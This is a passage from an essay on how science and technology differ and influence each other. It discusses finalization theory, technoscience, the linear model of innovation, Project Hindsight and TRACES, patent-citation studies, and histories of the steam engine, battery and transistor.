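Scaling up therefore requires new research. Keeping a technology stable can also mean controlling the people around it as well as the materials. Radder argues that people should ask whether they would want to live with those controls, and should not build the technology if the answer is no. Laboratory work seldom raises this question.

Manufacturers and scientists also differ in what they want to repeat. A manufacturer needs to reproduce a whole process, as fertiliser makers did with procedures from Justus von Liebig's experiments in organic chemistry. Scientists also want to obtain the same result by different processes, which Radder calls replicability. The first laser, in 1960, used a ruby crystal, and later that year another team produced laser light from a mixture of helium and neon. Getting the effect from such different materials gave physicists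 good reason to study lasing in general. Replicability is thus a practical test of a discovery, because a finding about nature should hold when the apparatus changes. A manufacturing process doesn't need to pass that test, since it may be useful even if it works in only one factory.

### Practical goals inside a theory

A practical goal can affect the content of a theory as well as the choice of topic. In the 1970s a group of German scholars based in Starnberg developed this idea into the finalization theory, named for the outside goals, or final ends, that come to direct a science. They divided the history of a science into three stages. In the first, researchers explore and classify without a theory that organises the field. In the second, they build such a theory and test it. In the third, the theory is mature and they can develop it towards practical goals, which produces new theories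 rather than just applications. The group's examples included the theories of air flow that physicists developed from classical hydrodynamics to build aeroplanes.

The group took its standard of maturity from the physicist Werner Heisenberg's idea of a "closed theory". Such a theory has enough concepts to cover its field, has proved correct in a number of cases, and gives good reason to expect it to hold in the rest. Once a theory is closed, scientists have little left to do for purely internal reasons, so outside goals can guide their work without distorting the basic theory.

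Research on nuclear fusion shows how a goal enters the theory. A reactor has to keep its plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, hot enough for long enough. As Radder reports the example, researchers multiply the plasma's temperature by the time for which the reactor contains it, call the product *τ*, and consider only arrangements in which

*τ* > *τ*₀,

where *τ*₀ is the minimum for a working reactor. (Physicists usually multiply by the plasma's density as well.) The social goal of safe and affordable electricity has become an inequality in plasma physics. The inequality tells theorists which plasmas to study, but whether their theory of those plasmas is correct still depends on how the plasmas behave.

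The three-stage history is less convincing. The group admitted that it fitted physics best. One of their own cases, nineteenth-century agricultural chemistry, had no closed theory behind it, so they had to use weaker notions such as "relative theoretical maturity". Climate scientists have also worked towards a practical goal without an obviously mature theory of the whole climate. These cases suggest that outside goals can shape a science well before it matures. Radder adds that the group overrated theory, because designing and manufacturing an aeroplane takes more than a good account of the air next to a wing. Critics in Germany also objected politically, accusing the group of promoting socialist control of research at the expense of academic freedom. The group's finding that research with a practical goal can produce original theory holds up best against these criticisms.

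### Technoscience

Some philosophers and sociologists go further and regard science and technology as inseparable, calling the combined activity technoscience. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in 1987 that people who establish scientific facts and people who build technical objects face the same problem. Both have to convince other people, control their behaviour, gather resources in one place, and get the fact or object to spread. He allowed only a difference of emphasis, in that scientists more often work on new and unexpected things and technologists more often consolidate existing ones.

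Latour's account describes well how laboratories and companies get support, but they need more than support. A bridge whose builders have convinced everybody will still fall if the steel is too thin. Latour could reply that the steel is one more thing whose behaviour the builders must control. But builders control steel by making it thicker and a planning committee by persuading its members, and an account that treats these as one task leaves out what the builders most need to know.

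Nordmann, Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Science vs. Technoscience*, argue that the change lies in the "work of purification", a term from Latour. In a traditional experiment, scientists try to separate nature's contribution from their own. For example, they make a vacuum above a column of mercury, but nature makes the mercury fall. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson had to make this separation too, because a signal produced by their own equipment would have been worthless. Technoscientific researchers have given it up, either because they cannot achieve it or because they do not need it. It may be impossible with laboratory animals bred for the experiment. It may be unnecessary for researchers who grow carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms), since they want an artificial structure and need not ask how much of it is natural.

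On this account, the typical scientific paper reports the test of a hypothesis, while the typical technoscientific paper reports that researchers have produced a phenomenon or made a tiny device. Scientific knowledge consists of true or well-supported propositions, and technoscientific knowledge consists of demonstrated capabilities to produce and control phenomena. Nordmann and colleagues distinguish both from engineering, which succeeds when a particular device works. They also describe science and technoscience as what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, deliberately pure descriptions used to compare real cases. Many research projects fit neither exactly.

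The claim to have such a capability is true or false, like the claim that a recipe for aspirin works, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Indifference to what is natural may also suit the people who make nanotubes, but not everyone who has to understand them. Researchers sometimes need to purify their samples. If a sample harms living cells, for example, a toxicologist must find out whether the harm came from the tubes or from metal left over from growing them.

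The philosopher Srđan Lelas reached a conclusion similar to Latour's by a different route. He argued that science discovers because it invents. Experimenters have to make something to learn anything, so Lelas called a theory "a condensed set of instructions" for building experimental apparatus. Radder agrees that experimenters need theory to understand what their equipment is doing, but denies that fundamental theories are instructions. Quantum mechanics is not enough to model a laser without further assumptions, let alone to build one. The ruby and gas lasers also count against Lelas. If the theory of lasing were only a set of instructions for building the ruby laser, it would not also apply to the helium-neon laser.

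### Ulcers, dinosaurs and a programming language

Scientists and inventors might use the same kind of thinking even if their results differ. In *Scientific Discovery and Technological Innovation*, Thagard and Croft (1999) compared the discoveries that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and that an asteroid collision killed the dinosaurs with the invention of the programming language Java. They found serendipity (a lucky accident), questioning and search in all three cases.

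*Explaining Scientific Change* (Thagard, 2022) traces the ulcer research to 1979, when the Australian pathologist Robin Warren found bacteria in stomach tissue from patients with digestive complaints. His colleague Barry Marshall then looked for the bacteria in other patients and found them in many who had ulcers or inflamed stomachs. The dinosaur research also began with a surprise. In the late 1970s, a team that included the geologist Walter Alvarez measured the metal iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction to learn how quickly the clay had settled. They found far too much iridium for that purpose and asked where it could have come from. Asteroids contain much more iridium than the Earth's crust does.

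Java grew out of a project that James Gosling, Mike Sheridan and Patrick Naughton started at Sun Microsystems in June 1991, according to the Computer History Museum's *James Gosling*. Normally a program had to be adapted for each type of computer. Java programmers could instead write for one imaginary computer, called a virtual machine, which other software imitated on each real one. The team first intended Java for consumer electronics. The growth of the World Wide Web, which they had not planned for, gave Java a much better use, because a web page has to work on many types of computer.

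Thagard and Croft distinguish scientific from technological thinking by its purpose. Scientists form laws and theories to explain observations, while inventors create technology to accomplish practical goals. The purpose also affects how each search ends. Warren and Marshall needed evidence that the bacteria caused the ulcers and were not merely living in damaged tissue. Gosling's team needed programs that ran properly on different machines, and there was no true programming language to discover.

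Three famous successes cannot show how often scientists and inventors think alike, and "questioning" and "search" are broad enough to describe a detective's work too. But the comparison does count against the idea that discovery and invention need two different kinds of mind. The ulcer case also shows how closely the results of discovery and invention can be connected. Later trials found that ulcers were much less likely to return in patients whose antibiotics had eliminated the bacteria, which showed that the treatment worked and gave strong evidence about the cause. Bunge was right that a rule's success does not prove a law, but a trial that compares patients with and without the bacteria can strongly support one.

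### The case for keeping them apart

In *The Case Against 'STEM'*, an essay in The New Atlantis, M. Anthony Mills (2021) defends the distinction between science and technology while accepting that the two overlap. He thinks the habit of grouping them under STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) has hidden a real difference. He argues that the more useful science becomes to technology, the harder it is to see that they are distinct. He calls this the Baconian paradox, after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who argued in 1620 that people should judge science by its practical results.

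Mills says that, roughly, science aims at explanation and technology at production. Scientists accept a theory because it explains better than its rivals, while engineers count a machine as successful at least partly because it works. Telescopes designed with false theories of optics worked, and electric lights worked when physicists believed in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, just as they have since physicists abandoned it.

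This version of the definition by aim avoids some of Radder's objections. Mills's criterion concerns the standards by which a community judges a piece of work. He does not claim that every scientist or engineer consciously has the right aim, and he accepts that some people contribute to both activities. Hard cases remain, such as genetic engineering, but Mills suspects that people exaggerate their number because they think mainly of fashionable fields. Few people would call the design of an air-conditioning system science or the study of insects engineering.

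Mills also points to institutions. During the nineteenth century engineers acquired college courses, professional societies and technical journals modelled on those of scientists, but kept their own schools and professional identity. Layton described the two communities as "mirror-image twins". Separate institutions are weaker evidence of a line than separate standards of success, since universities can divide subjects for reasons of history or prestige. In 1883 the physicist Henry Rowland complained that newspapers called telegraphs and electric lights science. He compared their makers to a cook, who does not become a chemist by inventing a tasty dish.

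Mills worries that blurring the distinction harms both science and technology in practice. If politicians value science only for its products, they will pay for research with an obvious use and neglect the rest. Technology will then suffer, because it often depends on findings that nobody sought for their usefulness. As evidence, he reports that American federal spending on basic science grew over the past half-century but fell as a share of the economy and of non-defence research spending. These figures are consistent with his explanation but do not prove it. A government can understand the distinction and still prefer research that promises results before the next election, and companies avoid basic research because they cannot be sure of profiting from it.

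### Whether a difference of degree is enough

Even if science and technology differ only by degree, the differences can still explain a good deal. How long a device must run, and how far its surroundings differ from a laboratory, help to explain why a successful experiment may be decades away from a product. The label "technology" explains much less. Similarly, no exact height separates a hill from a mountain, but altitude still predicts the temperature at which water boils, so a cook learns more from a village's altitude than from knowing that it is on a mountain.

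Forecasters can also manage without a firm line if they can estimate how much scientific and how much technological work a project needs. Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight spent finding out why earlier designs failed and two spent devising and building new ones. A tool that doubles the speed of devising and building cuts the project to nine years. If the proportions are reversed, the same tool cuts it to six. Neither project is purely science or purely technology, but calling both "research and development" would hide the three-year difference.

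A forecast that treats discovery and invention separately is least reliable when the same work involves both, as when engineers build a prototype partly to sell and partly to learn why the last one broke. A forecaster can calculate the completion date twice, counting the months spent on such work first as discovery and then as invention. If the two dates are years apart, the forecast depends on a boundary that nobody knows how to draw.

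## Does technology follow from basic science?

When governments decide which research to pay for, they have to assume something about how much invention depends on science. The best-known view is the linear model. As Godin (2009) states it in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, basic research comes first, followed by applied research and then development. Industry then produces the new technology on a large scale, and it spreads through the economy.

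The model combines the claim that the stages come in this order with the claim that inventions depend on the findings of basic research. Suppose a firm builds a pump that fails, asks a physicist why, and redesigns it using a law discovered fifty years earlier. The work did not follow the order, but the working pump still depended on basic research. Evidence against the first claim is therefore not enough to refute the second.

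### What Bush wrote in 1945

Most accounts attribute the linear model to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the American government's wartime research agency. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Bush for advice on science after the war, and Bush delivered his report, *Science the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), to President Truman in July 1945. Bush argued that the government should pay for basic research in universities and research institutes and let the scientists there choose their subjects.

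Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends" and gain general knowledge of nature from it. This knowledge helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them, so applied research is needed to complete the solutions. Bush called the results of basic research "scientific capital" and the research itself "the pacemaker of technological progress". He thought new products rest on new principles, which come from research "in the purest realms of science". Americans had done well in the nineteenth century by building on European discoveries, but Bush warned that a nation that relied on others for its basic science would now fall behind in industry.

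Bush's claim that new products depend on new principles is too strong. People often make new products from old principles, and Davis designed his wing without a correct theory of why it worked. Bush also made a more cautious claim, that industrial progress "would eventually stagnate" if people neglected basic research for long. This is more plausible but hard to test, because no industrial country has given up basic research for decades.

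Bush wrote much less about the order of steps from research to product. He noted "the variety of paths which lead to productive advance" and that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. He argued for funding on statistical grounds, since some fraction of basic research is certain to prove useful but nobody can predict which projects will. He placed much of the government's own research between basic and applied. He also gave credit to development, noting that penicillin reached the troops quickly because the government had coordinated the work of getting it from the laboratory into large-scale production. He did not set out a fixed series of stages in the main chapters or explain there how a finding becomes a product.

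The political scientist Donald Stokes argues in *Completing the Bush Model* that many of Bush's readers took "without thought of practical ends" as the definition of basic research, although Bush defined it by its search for general laws. They concluded that wanting to understand something must conflict with wanting to use it. Bush was partly responsible for this reading, because he also warned that applied research would drive out pure research wherever people mixed the two.

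Bush had little need for a detailed model. According to *Technology and basic science* (Oliveira, 2014), he wanted generous public funding for basic research without government control over how scientists spent it. To justify that, he only had to argue that technology ultimately comes from science. His advisers did not all share one view. Two historians of science worked with two economists, Paul Samuelson and Rupert Maclaurin, for the Bowman Committee, one of the groups that prepared material for Bush's report. Backhouse and Maas found that different models of science competed in the committee's recommendations.

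### Who built the linear model

Benoît Godin, a historian of ideas about innovation, argues in *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) that the linear model came from three groups, not from Bush, and was built in three steps. Natural scientists in universities and industry presented basic research as the source of applied research. Business school researchers added development, and economists later added production and diffusion.

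Godin found a first version of the whole sequence in a 1928 paper by Maurice Holland, who ran the engineering and industrial research division of the U.S. National Research Council. Holland called it the "research cycle" and used it to persuade companies to set up laboratories. As evidence, he pointed out that the leading firms on the New York Stock Exchange were those best known for research. This is weak evidence, because successful firms can more easily afford laboratories. During the Depression, Holland asked 1,600 companies about their research budgets. Only 231 replied. Their figures showed a decline, but he concluded that spending had held up remarkably well. Companies that had closed their laboratories may have been less likely to answer.

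Bush chaired Holland's division from 1936 to 1940, so he had probably met the idea before he wrote his report, but we don't know whether he took anything from it. The sequence soon appeared in the second annual report of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950, partly following Bush's proposal. The NSF report, quoted in Works in Progress' *innovation is not linear*, described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which each stage "depends upon the preceding".

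The historian David Edgerton nevertheless argued in 2004 that the linear model "did not exist". According to Oliveira, Edgerton also looked for the model under other names and concluded that nobody had ever advocated it. But Edgerton complains in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* that the idea is built into histories of technology, even though "no academic would be seen dead advocating" it.

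Matthieu Ballandonne, a historian of economics, found that the phrase is much younger than the idea, and Oliveira dates it to the 1980s. In 1986 the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg used it in an influential paper that attacked the model. Oliveira regards the model as a straw man, at least as a description of Bush's views. In this literature an "innovation" means a profitable invention, a sense that became common only in the 1970s. Oliveira notes that the word does not appear in Bush's report.

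The model's late name is poor evidence that nobody believed it earlier, since critics often name a position that its supporters take for granted. The NSF's annual report counts against Edgerton's general claim because it states both the order and the dependence. But the passage is short, leaves out production and diffusion, and comes from an agency that was defending its budget. Most likely, officials and promoters of research did believe a simple version of the model, but hardly any scholars developed it into a theory. This also fits Godin's evidence, since the supporters he found were mostly industrialists, consultants and business schools, whereas later critics treated the model as the self-interested view of academic scientists.

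Godin thinks statistics are a main reason the model has survived so much criticism. Governments collect figures on research spending under the headings of basic research, applied research, and development. Once officials have a separate figure for each stage, they can easily discuss policy as if one stage led to the next.

### What the critics showed

Kline and Rosenberg objected mainly that the model exaggerated the role of science and left out the ways in which later stages affect earlier ones. They considered design the central process in innovation. Their example was the bicycle, which people invented without an adequate analysis of why it stays upright. They wrote that if science had to come first, nobody would have invented it.

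The bicycle refutes the claim that every invention starts with science, but one example cannot show how common such inventions are. Stokes warned that the linear sequence was such an easy target that critics neglected the more important claim, which Bush did make, that scientific discoveries are the source of technological progress. *In defence of the linear model* (Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo, 2010) also accepts some of the criticisms but argues that many rest on loose interpretations of the model.

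Kline and Rosenberg also argued that an inventor draws on everything people know about nature, of which the past year's research is a tiny part. They called it "ludicrous" to suppose that anyone could produce important innovations from the last two years' science alone. Oliveira sees this as an attempt to weaken the case for paying for current research. But existing knowledge consists of research that was once new, so the argument is better evidence of a long delay between research and its use than of a small benefit from research. Anyone who wants to measure the benefit therefore has to decide how far back to look.

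### Project Hindsight

The U.S. Department of Defense made the first large attempt at such a measurement. In July 1965 Harold Brown, its director of research and engineering, ordered a study of whether the department's spending on research had led to better weapons. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of technical specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment. The equipment included the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.

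Each team compared a system with the older one that had done roughly the same job, and listed the science and technology that only the newer system used. It then traced each item back to "research or exploratory development events", the project's term for a new idea and the work that first tested it. One component might depend on a single event or on a long chain of them. The teams spent about three months on each system, went back no further than the end of the Second World War, and identified 710 events in total.

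In the best-known result, the teams classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and only 9 per cent as science. Most of the science was directed research, done to solve an assigned problem. Undirected research, which aimed only to extend knowledge, made up 0.3 per cent of the total, or about two events out of 710. Sixty-one per cent of the events were aimed at a particular military system. More than 85 per cent of the technological events happened after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem.

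*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, stressed that each weapon system had improved through a combination of many innovations. Only 10 per cent of these innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon. The figure is low partly because the teams were looking for things that the earlier weapon had not used. Still, it suggests that an army cannot get a much better missile just by recombining what it already knows.

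The project also found that 95 per cent of the knowledge in the department's weapons came from research that the department, which sponsored the project, had supported directly or indirectly. Over the main period of the study, the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If the department had drawn on all this work in proportion to spending, nearly 40 per cent of the knowledge would have come from research that others had paid for. The report's preface used the 95 per cent figure to justify asking for more money. But "indirectly" is a broad term, and the people who traced the events included many of the department's own staff.

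The preface is much more cautious about basic science than later summaries of the project. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned there that the teams had not comprehensively studied how science affects technology, and added that basic researchers clearly contribute by educating the people who become inventors. A study that counts events misses this contribution, because it would not count a physics course that a missile designer took in 1940 as an event.

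### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation (NSF) had an interest in the result because its purpose was to fund basic research. It commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, and some NSF staff worked closely with the researchers. The study appeared in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)*.

The TRACES researchers chose five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way for chemists to study reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They traced the events behind each innovation back as far as they thought useful, in some cases to the 1850s. They then divided these events into non-mission research (their term for basic research), mission-oriented research,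 and development and application.

The account of ferrites begins with research in 1895 on the chemistry of crystals. Work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism followed, with gaps of many years, in public and private laboratories in several countries. Activity peaked in the 1930s, when researchers developed several types of ferrite. The account ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers became the first to use the material commercially.

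About 70 per cent of the events in the five histories were non-mission research, and these were most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation. The National Science Foundation concluded that non-mission research had "provided the origins" of each innovation.

Five cases is a small sample, and the selection may have favoured science. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are tools for scientists, so we would expect scientists to have done much of the work behind them. The method also set no natural limit on how far back to look. Almost any modern device uses metals, electricity or chemicals, so a historian who keeps going back will eventually reach somebody who was studying nature out of curiosity. Showing that such work came earlier is not enough to show that the innovation would have failed or come much later without it.

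### Why the two studies disagreed

The studies reached opposite verdicts, and critics of Hindsight usually blamed its short time horizon. That was only one of several differences.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| Knowledge included | Only what the previous system had not used | Anything important to the innovation |
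| How far back | To 1945, about 20 years | To the 1850s in some cases |
| Classes of event | Science or technology, with science split into directed and undirected | Non-mission research, mission-oriented research, development and application |
| Share of research with no application in view | 0.3 per cent | About 70 per cent |

A made-up example shows how much a short time horizon alone can reduce the measured share of non-mission research. Suppose that an invention has 100 events behind it, 70 of them non-mission research. Because non-mission research tends to come early, suppose that only 14 of those 70 fall within the last twenty years, compared with 26 of the other 30. A researcher who looks back twenty years will find 40 events, of which 14, or 35 per cent, are non-mission research. The short horizon has halved the share, but 35 per cent is still more than a hundred times Hindsight's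 0.3 per cent. Unless non-mission research was far more concentrated in the distant past than this example assumes, something else must explain most of the gap.

The two studies' figures probably differ partly because Hindsight compared each weapon with an older one. Engineers use Newton's laws to calculate the path of both an old missile and its replacement, so the laws do not count as a difference between them. Neither does any other science that engineers already used when they designed the older weapon. Hindsight therefore measured what people had needed to learn to improve an existing weapon, while TRACES measured what they had needed to learn for the innovation to exist at all. Both are reasonable things to measure, and one figure can be low while the other is high.

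The two studies also classified similar work differently. Hindsight counted making a new material or demonstrating a new concept as technology. In TRACES, such work could arguably count as non-mission research if the researcher had no application in mind. If a chemist made a new magnetic ceramic out of curiosity about its crystals, the work might therefore count as technology in Hindsight and as basic research in TRACES. Both studies also gave every event the same weight, even though the creation of the transistor, one of Hindsight's few basic-science events, affected far more of the 20 systems than a typical improvement to a single component.

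The dates of the events are evidence against the time horizon as the main explanation. If much relevant science lay just beyond Hindsight's limit, one might expect the number of events to rise towards the early end of the period, but it fell steeply. However, the method may have caused the fall. The teams relied on people searching their memories and old files, which makes recent events easier to find, and knowledge from the 1940s was more likely to be in the older weapons already. The Hindsight researchers suggested that others could repeat the comparison in a series of historical steps, or in one large step, such as from a military radio of 1916 to one of 1966. They admitted that the large step would be much harder because almost every part of the radio had changed.

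The studies agree more about how long research takes to reach use than about how much each kind of research contributes. The Hindsight teams found that directed research took about nine years to reach a weapon and that some undirected research took twenty years or more, which is consistent with the TRACES peak at twenty to thirty years. If undirected research usually takes that long, a study with a twenty-year limit will miss most of it. A government that wants a better torpedo within ten years would then do well to fund directed research, but could not conclude from Hindsight that undirected research is useless.

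Neither study can show how much basic research to fund now. Both started from successes and worked backwards, so they left out undirected research that led nowhere and directed projects that failed. Even if TRACES is right about the innovations of the 1960s, its findings may not apply to later ones. The development of ferrites relied a good deal on chemistry from 1895, but engineers might since have come to rely mostly on established science, and a study of old innovations would not reveal the change.

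### What citations from patents can prove

Researchers can now study millions of inventions instead of 20 weapons or five innovations. A patent usually lists relevant earlier patents and publications, some of which are scientific papers. A computer can match these references to databases of papers and follow the links.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used this method in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), which covers 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They measured how many steps separate each patent from the nearest paper. A patent that cites a paper is one step away, a patent that cites no papers but cites a patent that does is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 per cent of patents were linked to an earlier paper by some chain of citations, and that 80 per cent of the papers with at least one citation were linked to a later patent. The typical distance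 was two to four steps. Patents that cited papers directly also had more influence on later patents than other patents.

These figures suggest a much closer connection than Hindsight's, but a chain of citations is weaker evidence than a direct citation. If, say, half of all citations reflect real use of the earlier work, and each link is independent, a chain of three links has a one in eight chance of reflecting real use throughout. A patent may have many such chains, which makes it more likely that at least one reflects real use, but the method selects the shortest chain, whether or not it is the most informative. A short chain may also mean little, because most items in a large enough network are within a few steps of each other.

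Han and Magee (2017), in *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, divided 605,212 American patents into 44 fields of technology and sorted the papers that the patents cited into 176 scientific categories. In 2010 patents in the average field cited papers from 36 categories, and 124 of the categories were each cited by patents in at least 30 per cent of the fields. A government that wanted to help one industry would therefore have trouble picking a single science to support.

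They also tested whether closely related technologies draw on similar science. They measured how often patents in two fields cited each other and how similar the papers cited by the two fields were. The correlation between these measures was 0.564, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. This suggests that shared science is partly why some technologies are related, but a correlation cannot show whether the science or the technology came first. They had some direct evidence about the order from small clusters of patents and papers that had suddenly become active. New patent clusters sometimes appeared before the related scientific topics, but usually did not.

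Among all these patents, which cited 395,338 papers, Han and Magee knew of only one clear case in which new science led more or less directly to a new technology, though they thought there might be a handful of others. The clear case was the spin-valve sensor, which reads data from magnetic disks and relied on a discovery that later won a Nobel prize. Han and Magee gave an informed impression rather than a count, since they had not examined every patent for such a path. Still, it suggests that the simplest version of the linear model describes very few inventions.

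Citations in patents are hard to interpret because they serve a legal purpose. In the United States, applicants have to tell the patent office about earlier work that they know could affect whether their invention deserves a patent, and the examiner can add more. An applicant may therefore cite a paper that the inventor read only after finishing the work, or never read. A citation is good evidence that somebody thought the paper relevant to the patent, but much weaker evidence that the inventor learned from it, and weaker still that the invention would not exist without it.

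Where a citation appears in a patent also matters. *In-Text Patent Citations* (2020), by Kevin Bryan, Yasin Ozcan and Bhaven Sampat, compared the papers listed on the front page of patents with those mentioned in the text. Only about a quarter of the papers on the front page also appeared in the text, and less than a third of those in the text appeared on the front page. Their checks suggested that citations in the text are a better guide to what inventors had used. Researchers who count different citations in the same patents could therefore disagree about which science mattered.

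A missing citation is even weaker evidence that an invention didn't depend on science. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to design cranes, but they don't cite Newton in crane patents because knowledge that old cannot affect whether a crane is new. Inventors also learn from textbooks, conversations and former students of scientists, and companies keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them. Citations can therefore exaggerate the influence of recent papers and miss the influence of older science.

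Testing whether science causes invention requires comparing what happens with more science and with less. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat came close to this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019). They studied grants from the U.S. National Institutes of Health, whose rules for ranking applications sometimes give one area of research more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. They estimated that an extra $10 million in grants led to between two and three additional patents by private companies. They connected grants to patents through citations, so they could have missed some links, but the differences in funding give them a much better reason to say that the research caused the patents than citations alone would. Their result applies to biomedicine, where companies stay unusually close to academic research, and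 it may not hold for other technologies, such as bicycles or bridges.

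## How do discovery and invention feed each other?

Studies of patent citations can show what inventors take from scientists, but not the reverse. Historians can trace influence in both directions by putting the events behind a single device in order. The steam engine, the battery and the transistor are the usual examples, and several general models of research are based on cases like these.

### The steam engine came before the science of heat

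In 1712 the English ironmonger Thomas Newcomen built the first steam engine that mine owners widely adopted to pump out water. Nobody then had a theory of how heat produces motion. Shapere points out that after the engine existed, scientists still had to develop clear concepts of temperature, energy and entropy before they could create thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared AI with this history.

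Newcomen's engine did depend on the earlier discovery that air exerts pressure. A boiler filled a cylinder with steam at about atmospheric pressure. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so the air above pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. Air presses on each square metre with a force of about 100,000 newtons, so it could push Newcomen's piston, which was 53 centimetres across, with up to 22,000 newtons, roughly the weight of two small cars. The actual force was lower because some steam always remained in the cylinder.

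Natural philosophers had discovered air pressure in the previous century. Evangelista Torricelli made a mercury barometer in 1643, and in the 1650s Otto von Guericke used his new air pump to remove the air from a pair of joined metal hemispheres, which teams of horses could not pull apart. In 1690 Denis Papin showed with a small cylinder that condensing steam could make the atmosphere drive a piston. Shapere cites the historian Donald Cardwell, who held that von Guericke's speculations led to the first steam engine. It is less certain how much of this work Newcomen knew. The engine therefore came before thermodynamics but after the discovery of air pressure. That discovery owed something to an older invention, the suction pump, because natural philosophers had been trying to explain why it could not raise water more than about ten metres.

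James Watt greatly improved the steam engine in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) quotes a letter in which Watt credited part of his firm's success to "the accurate philosophy of the last age", meaning its natural science, and also credited the enterprise and wealth of his own time. He named no particular law, so the letter is better evidence for the influence of scientific habits, such as careful measurement, than for that of any theory.

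Nuvolari notes that the theory of heat engines followed a practical argument over whether engines performed better with high-pressure or low-pressure steam. In 1824 the French army officer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In later notation,

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*c/*T*h,

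where *T*h is the temperature of the boiler and *T*c that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. A boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C give a limit of 19 per cent. Steam at higher pressure is hotter, and a boiler at 200 °C raises the limit to 36 per cent. Newcomen's engines had turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's heat into useful work, so engineers now knew both that large gains were possible and where to look for them. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel used thermodynamics to plan a new kind of engine. One engine had led to a science, and the science helped an inventor to design another.

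### The battery opened a new field

Before 1800, experimenters produced electricity mainly by rubbing materials together, which gave only brief discharges. In the 1780s the Italian physician Luigi Galvani noticed by accident that a dead frog's leg twitched when it touched two different metals. Galvani thought the electricity came from the animal, but Alessandro Volta thought it came from the metals. In 1800 Volta announced that a pile of zinc and silver discs, separated by card soaked in salt water, produced a steady current without any animal tissue.

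Shapere traces two lines of research from Volta's battery. Chemists used it to break compounds apart. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle split water into hydrogen and oxygen within weeks of hearing about it, and in 1807 Humphry Davy isolated potassium and sodium. Davy and the Swedish chemist Jacob Berzelius proposed that electrical attraction holds compounds together. Later chemists corrected this idea and replaced it with theories of how many bonds each kind of atom can form. Physicists studied the current itself. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that a current deflects a compass needle, and in 1831 Michael Faraday found that a moving magnet produces a current. James Clerk Maxwell brought electricity, magnetism and light into one theory. The two lines met in the twentieth century, when quantum mechanics explained both light and chemical bonds.

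Volta misunderstood his battery. He believed that contact between the metals was enough to keep the current flowing, but the energy comes from chemical reactions, which is why a battery runs down. His error did not stop other people from using the device to make discoveries.

Shapere accepts that this history is simplified. People already had theories of electricity, and the battery was only one cause of the research that followed. He still thinks any careful history must explain why a single invention started so much science. One likely reason is that scientists could use the battery as an instrument. Davy and Ørsted could not have done their experiments without a steady current. The steam engine gave scientists a puzzle about heat, but few of them needed an engine to do their experiments. The discoveries also led to further inventions. As Works in Progress points out, electric generators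 depend on what Faraday found in 1831, though they came into wide use only decades later.

### The transistor arrived with its explanation

By the 1940s telephone companies were using vacuum tubes to strengthen weak signals, but the tubes were bulky, ran hot and burned out. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, wanted a replacement made of solid material. Its researchers built on the work of physicists who had already identified semiconductors, materials such as germanium that conduct electricity better than glass but worse than copper, and had used quantum mechanics to explain them. Without that work, Works in Progress argues, Bell Labs would never have created a semiconductor group.

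In 1945 William Shockley designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a semiconductor. His calculations predicted a clear effect, but the experiments showed none. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field, so he and Walter Brattain began to study surfaces. In December 1947 they built the point-contact transistor by pressing two gold contacts, a fraction of a millimetre apart, onto a piece of germanium, and it amplified a signal.

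They had also found the transistor effect. Current in this germanium consisted mostly of moving electrons, but one contact was adding "holes", gaps left by missing electrons that behave like positive charges. The holes increased the current at the other contact. Bardeen and Brattain at first thought that the holes travelled along the surface. Shockley suspected that they could also travel through the crystal, and in January 1948 he used this idea to design a transistor with three layers of semiconductor. The next month John Shive got amplification with contacts on opposite faces of a thin piece of germanium, which was good evidence that Shockley was right. Bell Labs had a working version of Shockley's junction transistor in 1950, and this became the standard design.

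Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley are famous as inventors, but they won the 1956 Nobel prize in physics for research on semiconductors and the discovery of the transistor effect. Narayanamurti (2022) writes in *Technoscientific Research* that the invention and the discovery "catalyzed each other nearly simultaneously". Carnot's theory came 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and Faraday's moving magnet came 31 years after Volta's battery, but a better account of how the transistor worked came only weeks after the first one was built. Three famous cases cannot establish a trend, and the gap was short for the transistor partly because the same group did the theory and the building, and because each prototype also tested the theory.

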